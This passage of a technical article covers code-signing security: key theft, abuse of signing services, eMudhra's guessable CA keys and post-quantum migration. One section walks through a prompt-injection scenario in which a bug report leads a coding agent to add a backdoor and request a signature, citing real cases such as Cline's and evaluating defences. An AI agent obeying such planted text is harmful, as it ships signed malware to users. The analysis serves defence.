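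OpenAI said the root cause was a misconfigured workflow. The workflow referred to an outside component by a floating tag, a label that can later point to different code, instead of by the hash of a specific commit. It also set no minimum age for new packages, so it could install a malicious release as soon as one appeared. Correcting these settings makes it harder for malware to get into the job, but the job that runs newly downloaded code would still have access to the signing key.

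### What a signing service would have changed

If OpenAI had kept the key in a signing service and given the job only permission to use it, the malware couldn't have copied the key. OpenAI could have withdrawn the job's permission the same day and compared the service's log with its own list of builds. If every signature had matched a build, the company might have kept its certificate and spared its users an update.

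But the malware could have requested signatures while the job was running, or altered an app just before the job signed it. The log would have shown an extra request in the first case but nothing unusual in the second. Even one malicious signature might have forced OpenAI to revoke the certificate, which would again have affected its genuine apps. The notarisation material would have needed protection too.

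A signing service would have made more difference six weeks later, when the worm in the TanStack packages infected two OpenAI employees' computers and reached source code repositories that those employees could read. OpenAI disclosed in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that these repositories contained signing certificates for its iOS, macOS and Windows products. The attackers took "limited credential material" from the repositories. OpenAI doesn't say whether this included the certificates, but it replaced them and planned to revoke the old macOS certificate on 12 June, so Mac users had a second deadline for updating, five weeks after the first.

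Everyone who can read a repository can read a key stored in it, and each developer's copy may contain the key. With a signing service, the worm would have found no key on the two computers. At most, it could have used whatever signing permission the employees' logins had.

After the Axios attack, OpenAI had begun to phase in a minimum package age and software that checked where new packages came from. The two infected computers didn't yet have the settings that would have blocked the download.

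### Criminals as customers of signing services

A criminal can also get signing permission by registering with a signing service. In March 2025, researchers found malware signed with valid three-day certificates from Microsoft's Trusted Signing, now called Artifact Signing. TechRadar's *Key trusted Microsoft platform exploited to enable malware, experts warn* reports that Microsoft issued certificates in a company's name only if the company had operated for at least three years, but individuals could get approval faster in their own names. Microsoft revoked the certificates and suspended accounts, but the abuse continued.

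*Certified OysterLoader* (Walton, October 2025) describes how the Rhysida ransomware gang used such certificates. The gang bought search advertisements that led to fake download pages for Microsoft Teams and other programs. The signed installer put a back door on the victim's computer. Walton's company, Expel, tracked seven certificates in the gang's 2024 campaign and more than 40 in the 2025 campaign. By then, Microsoft had revoked over 200 certificates associated with the gang, most of them before anyone used them to sign malware.

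The group behind the fake Teams installers used signing services from SSL.com, DigiCert and GlobalSign as well as Microsoft's, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Revokes 200+ Fake Certificates Used in Teams Malware Attack*.

Walton points out that a 72-hour certificate is impractical to buy and resell in the usual way. One group sold signatures instead. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a website called SignSpace, where criminals uploaded malware and got it back with a valid signature. Its operators, whom Microsoft calls Fox Tempest, had offered the service since at least May 2025. They charged between $5,000 and $9,000, and customers who paid more moved up the queue.

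Fox Tempest created more than a thousand certificates through hundreds of Azure tenants and subscriptions. Because Microsoft requires customers to prove their identity, Microsoft thinks the group very likely used stolen identities from the United States and Canada. The group didn't need to attack an HSM, because Microsoft's service worked as designed and signed for accounts that had passed its checks.

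In February 2026, the group began giving its customers ready-made virtual machines. Each contained a signing script and a configuration file with a web address for signing, an account name and a certificate profile. A legitimate application needs the same settings to use Microsoft's service.

Revoking individual certificates could hardly stop a business of this size. If a thousand certificates had each lasted three days and the group had spread them evenly over a year, about eight would have been valid at any moment:

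`1,000 × 3 ÷ 365 ≈ 8`

Losing one would have left seven. The short lifetimes didn't help much either, because timestamped malware could remain valid until Microsoft revoked the certificate.

Microsoft therefore acted against both the accounts and the business. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026), the company unsealed a lawsuit in New York on 19 May, seized the SignSpace website and took hundreds of virtual machines offline. It also removed fraudulent accounts and made its identity checks stricter. Fox Tempest had already tried to move its customers to another signing service. Microsoft says it is working with other providers, which is necessary to stop a group expelled by one provider from moving to another.

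Microsoft found that all of Fox Tempest's signing activity came from an email address the group supplied and a very small number of IP addresses. A provider could look for this pattern, since hundreds of supposedly unrelated customers don't normally sign from the same few IP addresses. Only the provider can see it, because each customer's log covers just its own account.

### Stolen codes at DigiCert

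An attack on DigiCert in April 2026 falls between key theft and permission misuse. The attacker contacted DigiCert's support staff through customer chat and sent malware disguised as a screenshot. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack* reports that the malware infected two computers. DigiCert found one infection the next day but didn't find the other until 14 April, because the security software on that computer wasn't working properly.

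Support analysts could open customers' accounts and see the initialisation codes for certificates the customers had ordered. The attacker could use a code and an approved order to collect the certificate. DigiCert had correctly confirmed that the customers were real companies, but the attacker still obtained certificates in their names.

DigiCert revoked 60 certificates by 17 April and explicitly linked 27 of them to the attacker. Outsiders had reported 11 of those 27 after finding them on malware called Zhong Stealer. DigiCert has since hidden the codes from support staff who open a customer's account. A customer that kept its own keys in an HSM could still have suffered this attack, because the weakness was in how DigiCert issued new certificates.

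### Hostile text in front of an agent that can sign

An attacker who can influence what an agent reads may need neither a key nor an account. Suppose Fixer has permission to request signatures on shop releases. A stranger files a bug report on the project's public page with text that looks like instructions from the release team. In it, the stranger requests an urgent version with a "compatibility patch" that is really a back door.

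If Fixer follows these instructions, it adds the patch, builds the package and requests a signature. The login is valid, the key is correct and the number of requests is ordinary, so the signing service signs. It receives only a digest of the package, so it cannot detect the patch. The log entry also looks routine, because Fixer requests a signature twice a day.

Replacing Fixer's credential would shut out an intruder who had stolen it, but it would not end this attack, because the attacker never had the credential. The new one would be open to the same misuse for as long as Fixer could still read the bug report, so the 30 minutes in the earlier calculation could become days.

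Several findings from 2026 make the scenario realistic. Underhill (2026) reports in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's platform for managing software projects, could lead coding agents to sensitive data that the developer was allowed to see. Muncaster (2026) describes in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* Tenet Security research showing that coding agents could be tricked into running an attacker's code. In November, Worty and Madder (2026) showed in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* that an attacker could gain control over what OpenAI published as its official Codex package by putting hostile text in a bug report read by an agent that labels such reports.

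A similar weakness preceded an unauthorised release of Cline, another coding agent. In December 2025, Cline's developers added a Claude-based agent to sort incoming bug reports. Until 9 February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could use that agent as a first step towards taking over Cline's releases, according to Khan's *Clinejection*. The sorting job had no publishing credentials, as the software developer Willison noted, but it shared a build cache with jobs that did.

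On 17 February, an unknown person used a stolen npm token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) found one change, an install script that added OpenClaw, an unrelated and harmless open-source program. Cline published a corrected version about eight hours later and revoked the token. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the token's theft was reportedly connected to the bug-sorting agent.

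In that case, the attacker reached a publishing credential through hostile text and then used it directly. The agent never requested a signature or published anything. If the agent had been allowed to publish, the attacker could have published through it without stealing a credential.

Cline has since moved its npm publishing to OIDC, as GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) records. This removes the long-lived token, but a theft like the one at TanStack is still possible.

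### Defences and the delays they cause

Suppose the company makes about two shop releases per working day and each build takes ten minutes. It can make a misled agent less dangerous in several ways, some of which take more time than others.

The most useful change is to take signing permission away from Fixer. Fixer proposes a commit, and after review a fixed release program builds it on a clean machine and requests the signature. The extra build delays each release by ten minutes. The release program should finish installing and running outside code in one job, then pass the finished package to a second job that has the signing permission. In OpenAI's case, this split would have kept the Axios malware away from the certificate. The jobs also mustn't share a cache, as Cline's experience shows.

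With separation, a change has to pass a review before anything signs it, and instructions in a bug report can't reach the program that asks for signatures. Separation doesn't remove a back door from the commit.

Limiting each key to one purpose adds no work to each release, although somebody has to set up the keys and tell customers which one to accept. Fixer could then sign test builds with a test key that customers' computers don't trust. The limit has to be enforced as well as stated in the key's name. Khan found that Cline's credentials for nightly builds had the same access as those for production releases, so taking over the nightly build job was enough to get production access.

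A reviewer can also approve a single digest, as the Cloud Signature Consortium's API allows. The service then refuses to sign the package if Fixer, or malware on its machine, changes it after the approval. The digest should come from the clean build, not from Fixer, so that the reviewer knows it belongs to the code they read. Every new build needs a new approval. If a reviewer takes 20 minutes to respond and the team rebuilds the package three times, the approvals delay the release by an hour.

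The service must compare the digests. The Plugin4Shell flaw shows what happens when software skips this check. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI let users pin a plugin to one reviewed commit. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the owner of the plugin's repository could still replace it with malicious code, without the user clicking anything. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that the agents asked for the pinned commit but never verified that the code they received matched it.

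Requiring a second person to approve each release guards against a careless or dishonest first reviewer, but it can cause the longest delay. If a release is ready at 18:00 on Friday and the second approver returns at 9:00 on Monday, it waits 63 hours. That may be acceptable for a new feature but not for a fix for a leak. The company could pay someone to be on call at weekends. An emergency route with only one approver would be quicker, but an attacker could plant text that describes a change as an emergency, so a person should have to open any such route.

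A sensible cap on signatures rarely delays anyone. If a company makes two releases a day and each needs one signature, a cap of four a day leaves room for mistakes. A fifth release would have to wait until the next morning or until someone authorised raised the cap. The same cap would have reduced the six signatures in the earlier intrusion to four. Caps are more effective against criminals who need signatures in bulk than against an attacker with one target, since the unauthorised Cline release needed only one upload. Even a bulk operation like Fox Tempest, however, could have spread its requests over hundreds of accounts to stay under the cap.

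Alerts don't slow down signing, but they arrive after the signature exists. An alert for an unfamiliar login or location would miss the misled Fixer, because its request comes from the usual place. The company should instead compare each signature with a list of approved releases that Fixer can't edit. It can also hold every signed package for an hour before publishing it, which gives someone time to respond but also delays urgent repairs.

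Customers can add their own delay by refusing packages below a certain age. The Hacker News reports that Docker and PyPI's maintainers both recommend this. Cline's unauthorised version was the current version for about eight hours, so a project with a one-day minimum would normally have avoided it. That project would also wait a day for security fixes unless somebody made an exception.

### When the approver is another agent

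A company that wants to avoid these waits may ask a second agent to approve releases, since an agent can answer in seconds at any hour. But if the second agent reads the same bug report as Fixer, the report may mislead both.

Suppose the hostile text misleads Fixer in 10% of attempts and would also mislead the second agent in 10%. If the two failures were independent, the text would get past both agents in 1% of attempts. If the second agent uses a similar model, though, text that works on Fixer will probably work on it as well. Say that it is misled in 90% of the cases where Fixer is:

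| | Fixer misled | Second agent misled when Fixer is | Both misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Same text, similar model | 10% | 90% | 9% |

In the second row, the extra approval lowers the attacker's chance of success only from 10% to 9%. The 1% chance in the first row understates the overall risk, because a stranger can file many bug reports. 100 independent attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

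The defences differ in how much they depend on the approver's judgment:

| Defence | If the approver is a misled agent |
|---|---|
| Separate build and signing | Fixer still can't request a signature, but the release program signs the back door once the second agent approves it |
| One purpose for each key | Still confines test keys to test builds, but the release key signs the approved back door |
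| Approval tied to a digest | Fails, because the agent approves the digest of the malicious package |
| Second approver | Fails, because both approvals rest on the same text |
| Cap on signatures | Still limits the number, provided that no agent can raise the cap |
| Alert on unexpected signatures | Fails if the alert relies on the agent's approval, because the release appears on the approved list |

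The company could show the second agent only the code change and a fixed set of rules, without the bug report. This helps, but Fixer wrote the change after reading the hostile text, so a comment in the code could still contain the attacker's instructions. Running the second agent on a different model might make it harder to mislead with the same words, but the attacker could write a separate passage for each model.

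Ordinary programs are safer than agents for checks that people can define exactly. A short script can block any release that changes `release.yml` or the shop's access rules until a named person has approved it, and no wording in a bug report will change the result. The second agent can still look for mistakes and reject releases, as long as its approval alone never leads to a signature. The named person has to read the change itself, because a summary from either agent could repeat the attacker's description of the back door as a compatibility patch.

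## Weak keys, revocation and the change to new signature algorithms

Approvals and caps on signing are useless if outsiders can work out the private key from the public key. In October 2026, a researcher reported that anyone could do this for eight certificate authority keys.

### Eight private keys below 256

The keys belonged to intermediate authorities of eMudhra, an Indian company. An intermediate authority issues certificates to customers under the authority of a root that browsers and operating systems trust, so anyone with its key can issue certificates in other people's names. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, recovered all eight private keys on a laptop in less than a second:

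| Type of authority | Private keys |
|---|---|
| Website certificates (six) | 4, 56, 115, 155, 156, 230 |
| Code-signing certificates (two) | 66, 237 |

These are elliptic-curve keys on a curve called P-384. As with Ed25519, the private key is a number d, and the public key is a fixed starting point, G, added to itself d times. A proper P-384 key is a random number with about 10¹¹⁵ possible values, far too many to try. All of eMudhra's keys fitted into one byte, which leaves at most 255 values:

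```
point = G
for d = 1 to 255:
    if point equals the public key in the certificate:
        stop, because d is the private key
    point = point + G
```

For the key with the value 4, the program stops at the fourth point. Every P-384 key uses the same G, so a single list of 237 points is enough to find all eight keys.

The certificates looked normal because 4·G is an ordinary point on the curve. Software can recognise the identity point behind the Sigstore flaw as soon as someone submits it, but Helme notes that the only way to discover this weakness is to try small private keys.

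*eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the researcher, known as Wayne, signed the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the keys to prove that they were compromised. An attacker could have used key 66 to issue a code-signing certificate in the name of Alice's company, then signed a fake shop package without access to the company's own key.

eMudhra found no sign of misuse and said that the eight authorities had never issued publicly trusted certificates to websites or users. However, Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026) points out that nobody can rule out earlier misuse, because the keys were exposed for almost 18 months. Chrome requires website certificates to appear in public logs, and none from these authorities did. That is reassuring for Chrome's users, but it provides no evidence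 about forged code-signing certificates.

### What the HSM and the audits missed

eMudhra advertises that it generates keys inside certified HSMs. The weak keys came from a key ceremony, a scripted procedure for creating important keys, on 30 April 2025. Cisco Talos' *Compromised eMudhra intermediate certificates* (2026) explains that eMudhra was creating keys for 24 authorities when a "wrap/unwrap" step produced a second, weak set. (Wrapping encrypts a key so that it can leave an HSM, and unwrapping decrypts it again.) The two sets had similar labels, and eMudhra used weak keys in the certificate requests for eight of the authorities.

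An HSM gives a guessable private key, such as the number 4, the same protection as a random 384-bit number. Its certification covers the device, including its random number generator, but a faulty script can still import a key from elsewhere or select the wrong one. The usual proof of possession doesn't detect a weak key either, because whoever sends the certificate request does have that key.

Two independent audits also missed the problem, according to *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026). An auditor who only confirms that staff followed the written procedure will miss a mistake in the procedure itself.

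In June 2025, five weeks after the ceremony, eMudhra had to replace revocation lists that it had signed with the wrong private key, according to an incident report published by Mozilla (2025). Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), the public report on the weak keys, links to that earlier incident, but the link doesn't show that both had the same cause.

A company that creates its own signing keys can make three inexpensive checks:

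- Record a digest of each public key during the ceremony and compare it with the key in the finished certificate. This would reveal that somebody had picked a key from the wrong set.
- Ask the HSM for a signed statement that it generated the key itself, if the model supports this.
- Search for small private values and for public keys that appear more than once.

Somebody should also review the ceremony's scripts. Trail of Bits' *Calyx Institute HSM Provisioning Ceremony Scripts* (2026) describes a one-week review that found three issues. The most serious was that the scripts didn't check a factory reset well enough to rule out a rogue administrator key.

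### How a verifier learns that a key is bad

Revocation has no effect on the signature itself, which remains mathematically valid. It works only if the verifier finds out about it, which can happen in several ways:

- The verifier downloads a revocation list, which the certificate's issuer signs.
- The verifier asks the issuer's server about one particular certificate.
- The software's maker sends out its own block list.
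- The software's maker removes the root from its list of trusted authorities.

If the verifier can't reach the issuer to check for revocation, it must either reject the certificate or accept it unchecked. Rejecting is safer, but a failure of the issuer's server could then stop every installation. Accepting unchecked certificates gives little protection, because an attacker who controls the network can block the request.

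Browser makers used their own block lists to block eMudhra's compromised intermediate certificates. According to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla received the report of the compromise at 20:06 UTC on 17 October and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59. Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. eMudhra revoked the certificates within 14 hours.

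Chrome blocked digests of the eight public keys rather than individual certificates. Each key appeared in two certificates, one from eMudhra and one from Sectigo, another certificate authority. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that the block covered every certificate with those keys and required no browser update or restart.

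Blocking a key is also safer because a certificate authority may certify it again. In 2024, eMudhra revoked a customer's certificate because its key was compromised, then issued a new certificate for the same key a week later. Google reported the mistake four months later, according to the timeline published by Mozilla (2024).

Many programs other than browsers never check for revocation. Helme lists curl, Python, Node, Go, Java and package managers among those that rely on a stored list of trusted roots by default. Go's developers therefore released new versions that reject the eight keys directly. An agent such as Fixer uses these programs to download dependencies, often inside a container that nobody has rebuilt for months. eMudhra's own certificates for the eight authorities expire in April 2040, so an old container could keep trusting them for more than 13 years. The company using Fixer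 has to rebuild its containers as well as update its employees' browsers.

Nor did the trouble stop at eight authorities. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports the revocation of eight more and Microsoft's withdrawal of trust.

### Timestamps and the date of a theft

A certificate authority can revoke a code-signing certificate without invalidating everything signed with it. The authority can give a revocation date, and a verifier can still accept signatures with a trusted timestamp from before that date.

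Suppose a thief copies the shop's release key on 3 December and signs a back door on 8 December. The company discovers the theft on 10 December. It has meanwhile published version 2.4.0 on 20 November and version 2.4.1 on 5 December. The result depends on the revocation date:

| Revocation date | 2.4.0 | 2.4.1 | Back door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December, when the company discovered the theft | Valid | Valid | Valid |
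| 3 December, when the theft happened | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
| 1 November, the last day the company is sure the key was safe | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |

The theft date works best as the revocation date, though the company must sign 2.4.1 again with a new key. Using the discovery date would leave the back door's signature valid. If the company doesn't know when the theft happened, it has to use the last date on which it can show that the key was safe, and sign both versions again. Good records make this less disruptive. A signing service's log may narrow down the date, and an independent list of release digests lets customers accept the genuine files individually.

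eMudhra's keys were weak from the start, and anyone could have recovered them as soon as the certificates became available, so no signing date was safe. Even an accurate timestamp from May 2025 couldn't show that eMudhra had made a particular signature.

Chrome used dates differently for another eMudhra root, whose keys nobody had shown to be weak. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) announced that Chrome would keep trusting website certificates logged by 16 November but not those logged later. eMudhra's answers about its handling of keys hadn't satisfied Chrome's team. The cut-off gave existing customers time to move. That is reasonable when the concern is future conduct, but a similar cut-off would have been dangerous for the eight guessable keys.

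### Replacing the keys of 200 agents

Rotation means replacing a key with a new one. Suppose the company runs 200 agents, each with its own signing key, and replaces every key after 90 days. Routine and emergency rotation follow a different order:

| | Routine rotation | Emergency rotation |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Publish the new public key | Stop the old key from signing |
| Old key | Stays in use until verifiers have the new one | Verifiers reject it as soon as possible |
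| Interruption | None, if the two keys overlap | Agents can't sign until they have new keys |
| Earlier signatures | Remain valid | Valid only if the company can date them before the theft |
| Workload | About two agents a day | Possibly all 200 at once |

If each key takes five minutes of manual work, routine rotation takes about 11 minutes a day, and replacing all 200 keys would take nearly 17 hours. In both cases the company should destroy the old private key but keep the public key, because people still need it to check old signatures.

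A stolen agent key normally affects one agent, but a mistake in a shared script can affect every agent, just as one ceremony produced all of eMudhra's weak keys. Two agents started from copies of the same virtual machine may also generate the same key if the copies include the saved state of its random number generator.

Credentials that last an hour make most rotation automatic, but all the agents depend on the key that signs them. If someone steals that key, verifiers have to stop accepting it immediately, and all 200 agents will request new credentials within minutes. The company should rehearse this, because the issuing system normally handles those requests spread over an hour.

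Delays in real emergencies often come from people rather than cryptography. In a case that Mozilla (2024) published, eMudhra's support staff tried repeatedly to reach a customer whose private keys were exposed. After an attempt at 16:30 on 1 September 2024, they next tried at 10:10 the following day and got through. eMudhra revoked the four certificates 14 minutes later. Large organisations can be slow too. Mozilla's *Microsoft PKI Services* records that Microsoft's certificate authority missed a five-day limit for revoking certificates, even though, according to one commenter, Microsoft controls all the keys involved.

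The company should decide in advance who can revoke its agents' signing keys without asking anyone. It may still delay revocation, as OpenAI did to keep its genuine apps working, but only if it has another way to block new forgeries.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Rotating keys doesn't help if the signature algorithm becomes unsafe, because a new key would have the same weakness. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised the operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. If large enough quantum computers are built, they could break today's RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms.

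The NSA also gave a newer reason in a press release, saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). A joint statement by US agencies said that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

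In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

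The statement doesn't name any algorithm, describe the methods or specify the resources an attack would need. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, who said his company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needs replacing. This is sensible for planning, but it doesn't establish that anyone can forge an RSA, ECDSA or Ed25519 signature. A company shouldn't revoke its Ed25519 keys or reject its old receipts on this evidence, but it should find out where it uses these algorithms and how quickly it could replace them.

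The NSA's steps include taking an inventory of algorithms, setting up new certificate authorities, issuing new certificates and re-signing software. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) criticises the use of the word "immediately" for a programme that will take months or years. Some steps have to happen in order, because an organisation needs a new authority before it can issue new certificates. R Street therefore recommends starting at once without rushing new algorithms onto systems that can't handle them.

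*The Post-Quantum Transition, Protocol by Protocol* (Stevens, 2026) reports that NIST's final plan, published on 27 October, discourages RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2030 and disallows them under NIST standards after 2035. Federal agencies must move their most valuable systems to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031.

An attacker who can derive a private signing key from its public key can sign new files. Unlike encrypted messages, which an attacker can record now and decrypt years later, recorded signatures are of no similar use. Stevens points out that the danger ends only when the last verifier stops accepting the old keys. If the company's agents switch to a new algorithm in 2027 but customers' computers accept the old keys until 2034, an attacker who derives an old private key can still forge signatures during those seven years.

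### The size of post-quantum signatures

NIST published two standards for post-quantum signatures in 2024. ML-DSA (FIPS 204) relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA (FIPS 205) relies only on hash functions. Both produce much larger signatures than Ed25519. The sizes below come from the NIST standards, and the last column multiplies each signature by a million:

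| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signatures for a million receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | 64 MB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 2.4 GB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | 3.3 GB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | 4.6 GB |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 7.9 GB |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-128f | 32 | 17,088 | 17.1 GB |

The numbers 44, 65 and 87 indicate increasing levels of security. In SLH-DSA, "s" means small and "f" means fast. The "s" version has smaller signatures but takes longer to sign.

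A few extra kilobytes of signature data hardly matter for a package of several megabytes, but a receipt's signature can be larger than the record it protects. A system that writes a billion events a day would need about 2.4 terabytes of storage daily for ML-DSA-44 signatures alone.

Signed web requests have a tighter size limit. In the text encoding that HTTP headers use, an ML-DSA-44 signature takes 3,228 characters, and the smallest SLH-DSA signature takes 10,476. Many web servers reject headers longer than about 8,000 characters by default, so an agent couldn't send them an SLH-DSA signature without changes to the server.

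A company can save space by signing receipts in batches. If it arranges each 1,000 receipts in a hash tree and signs only the root, a million receipts need 1,000 signatures, which take 2.4 MB with ML-DSA-44. To show that a receipt belongs to a batch, the company supplies up to ten hashes, or 320 bytes. However, a receipt has no signature until its batch is complete. Until then, a crash could destroy it, or somebody could change it without leaving evidence. Small batches that close every few seconds would be a good compromise for busy agents.

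In November 2026, Anthropic published lattice research that the joint statement describes as unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the research includes a new quantum attack on the kind of problem ML-DSA relies on. Against ML-DSA as standardized, the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. The attack matters because it means larger keys would add less security than expected.

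The group expects the attack to improve but still recommends moving to the NIST standards, at the highest security level each application can support. For signatures, that would favour ML-DSA-87 where 4.6 GB per million receipts is acceptable. SLH-DSA is attractive for a root key that signs rarely and must last for decades, because it doesn't depend on lattices and its larger signatures matter little when there are few of them.

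### Signing twice during the change

A company can't switch all its customers to a new signature algorithm on the same day. During the change, it can sign each release with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA. Old clients check the Ed25519 signature, and new ones can check both. The Cryptography Incident Review Group encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations in this way.

Double signing protects customers only if their software requires the new signature. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker could forge Ed25519 signatures but not ML-DSA ones. The attacker would publish a malicious package with one forged signature and leave out the other:

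| Rule in the customer's software | Genuine package with both signatures | Malicious package with only Ed25519 |
|---|---|---|
| Check Ed25519 only | Accept | Accept |
| Accept either signature | Accept | Accept |
| Require both signatures | Accept | Reject |

Accepting a valid signature from either algorithm is the weakest rule, because a flaw in one algorithm is enough to get a forgery accepted. If both signatures are required, an attacker has to break both algorithms.

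A safe change therefore takes several steps. The company first distributes clients that understand ML-DSA, then begins signing with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA. Once nearly all customers have the new clients, it requires both signatures on new releases. Customers must get this rule separately from the package, like the expected identity in Sigstore, because an attacker could remove a note in the package saying that it should have two signatures. Much later, the company can drop Ed25519.

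Both signatures must cover the same file and the same details, such as its name and version. Otherwise an attacker might combine the first signature from one release with the second from another. The company should also keep the two private keys under separate permissions if it can, because an agent with access to both could misuse both. Signing twice adds only 64 bytes to each ML-DSA signature.

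### Preserving old signatures with new timestamps

A switch to ML-DSA protects new releases but not the evidence in old ones. If somebody learns to forge Ed25519 signatures in 2035, nobody will be able to distinguish a real receipt from 2026 from a forged one. The old timestamp won't help either if attackers can by then also break the algorithm the timestamp authority used.

The company can prevent this by getting a new timestamp while the old algorithms are still trustworthy. RFC 4998, an internet standard called *Evidence Record Syntax*, describes the method. For the shop package, the company would:

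1. check the old signature, certificate and timestamp, and keep proof that the certificate was not revoked when the company signed
2. compute a digest that covers all of these and the package itself
3. get a timestamp on that digest from an authority that signs with ML-DSA or SLH-DSA
4. repeat the procedure before the new algorithm or the authority's certificate becomes unreliable.

An investigator in 2035 would first check the new timestamp, dated March 2027 for example. It proves that the package and its old signature existed then, when nobody could practically forge such a signature. A forger in 2035 could produce a signature with the old algorithm but couldn't get a 2027 timestamp for it. The new timestamp has to cover both the package and the signature, because Sigstore's identity-point flaw showed that a signature alone may not identify a file.

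The company can cover a million receipts with one new timestamp by putting them into a hash tree and timestamping the root. The tree takes about 64 MB, so the company can store it once and compute inclusion proofs when an auditor asks. If the hash function weakens, the company has to build a new tree from the original receipts using a stronger function, so it can't rely on the digests alone.

A new timestamp preserves only the evidence that the old signature provided, so if a thief had already used the key in 2026, it would preserve the thief's signature too. The method also fails if the company waits until an attack is practical. Since Anthropic and OpenAI haven't said which algorithms are affected, it makes sense to begin with the evidence that must last longest, such as records for a contract or a legal dispute.

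### Support in signing services and Sigstore

Some signing services can already make post-quantum signatures. Google Cloud KMS introduced ML-DSA-65 and SLH-DSA-SHA2-128s as a preview in February 2025, and AWS KMS added all three versions of ML-DSA that June. A company could start signing its own receipts with one of these algorithms if its verification software supports it.

Agents' signing scripts will need changes because ML-DSA normally takes the whole message instead of a digest. NIST's standard also lets the caller hash the message together with a digest of the public key and send only the 64-byte result to the signing service. AWS supports this for messages over its 4,096-byte limit. A script that sends an ordinary SHA-256 digest as the message would get a valid signature on the digest, but a verifier checking that signature against the file would reject it.

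Software for the public also needs a certificate, and operating systems have to recognise the new algorithm. Certified hardware is scarce. R Street cites a count of only 16 post-quantum implementations certified under FIPS 140-3, the successor to FIPS 140-2, as of September 2026. The shortage may delay publicly trusted code signing in particular, because its rules require certified hardware for the key.

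Sigstore is further behind. In 2025, its shared format definitions gained names for ML-DSA-65 and ML-DSA-87, but marked both as experimental and not yet fully functional. Signing packages with ML-DSA in Cosign wouldn't be enough, because a client also relies on Fulcio's signature on the certificate, the timestamp authority's signature and Rekor's signature on the log. Fulcio and Rekor v2 launched with elliptic-curve keys. Fulcio also relies on the build platform's signature on the OIDC token, so an attacker who could forge a token would get a genuine certificate, whatever algorithm the package used.

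If the company moves its release key to ML-DSA but still lets its own agents log in with tokens signed with a weaker algorithm, an attacker can forge a token and ask the signing service for a post-quantum signature. The inventory should therefore include the keys behind login tokens, grants and timestamps as well as the keys that sign packages.
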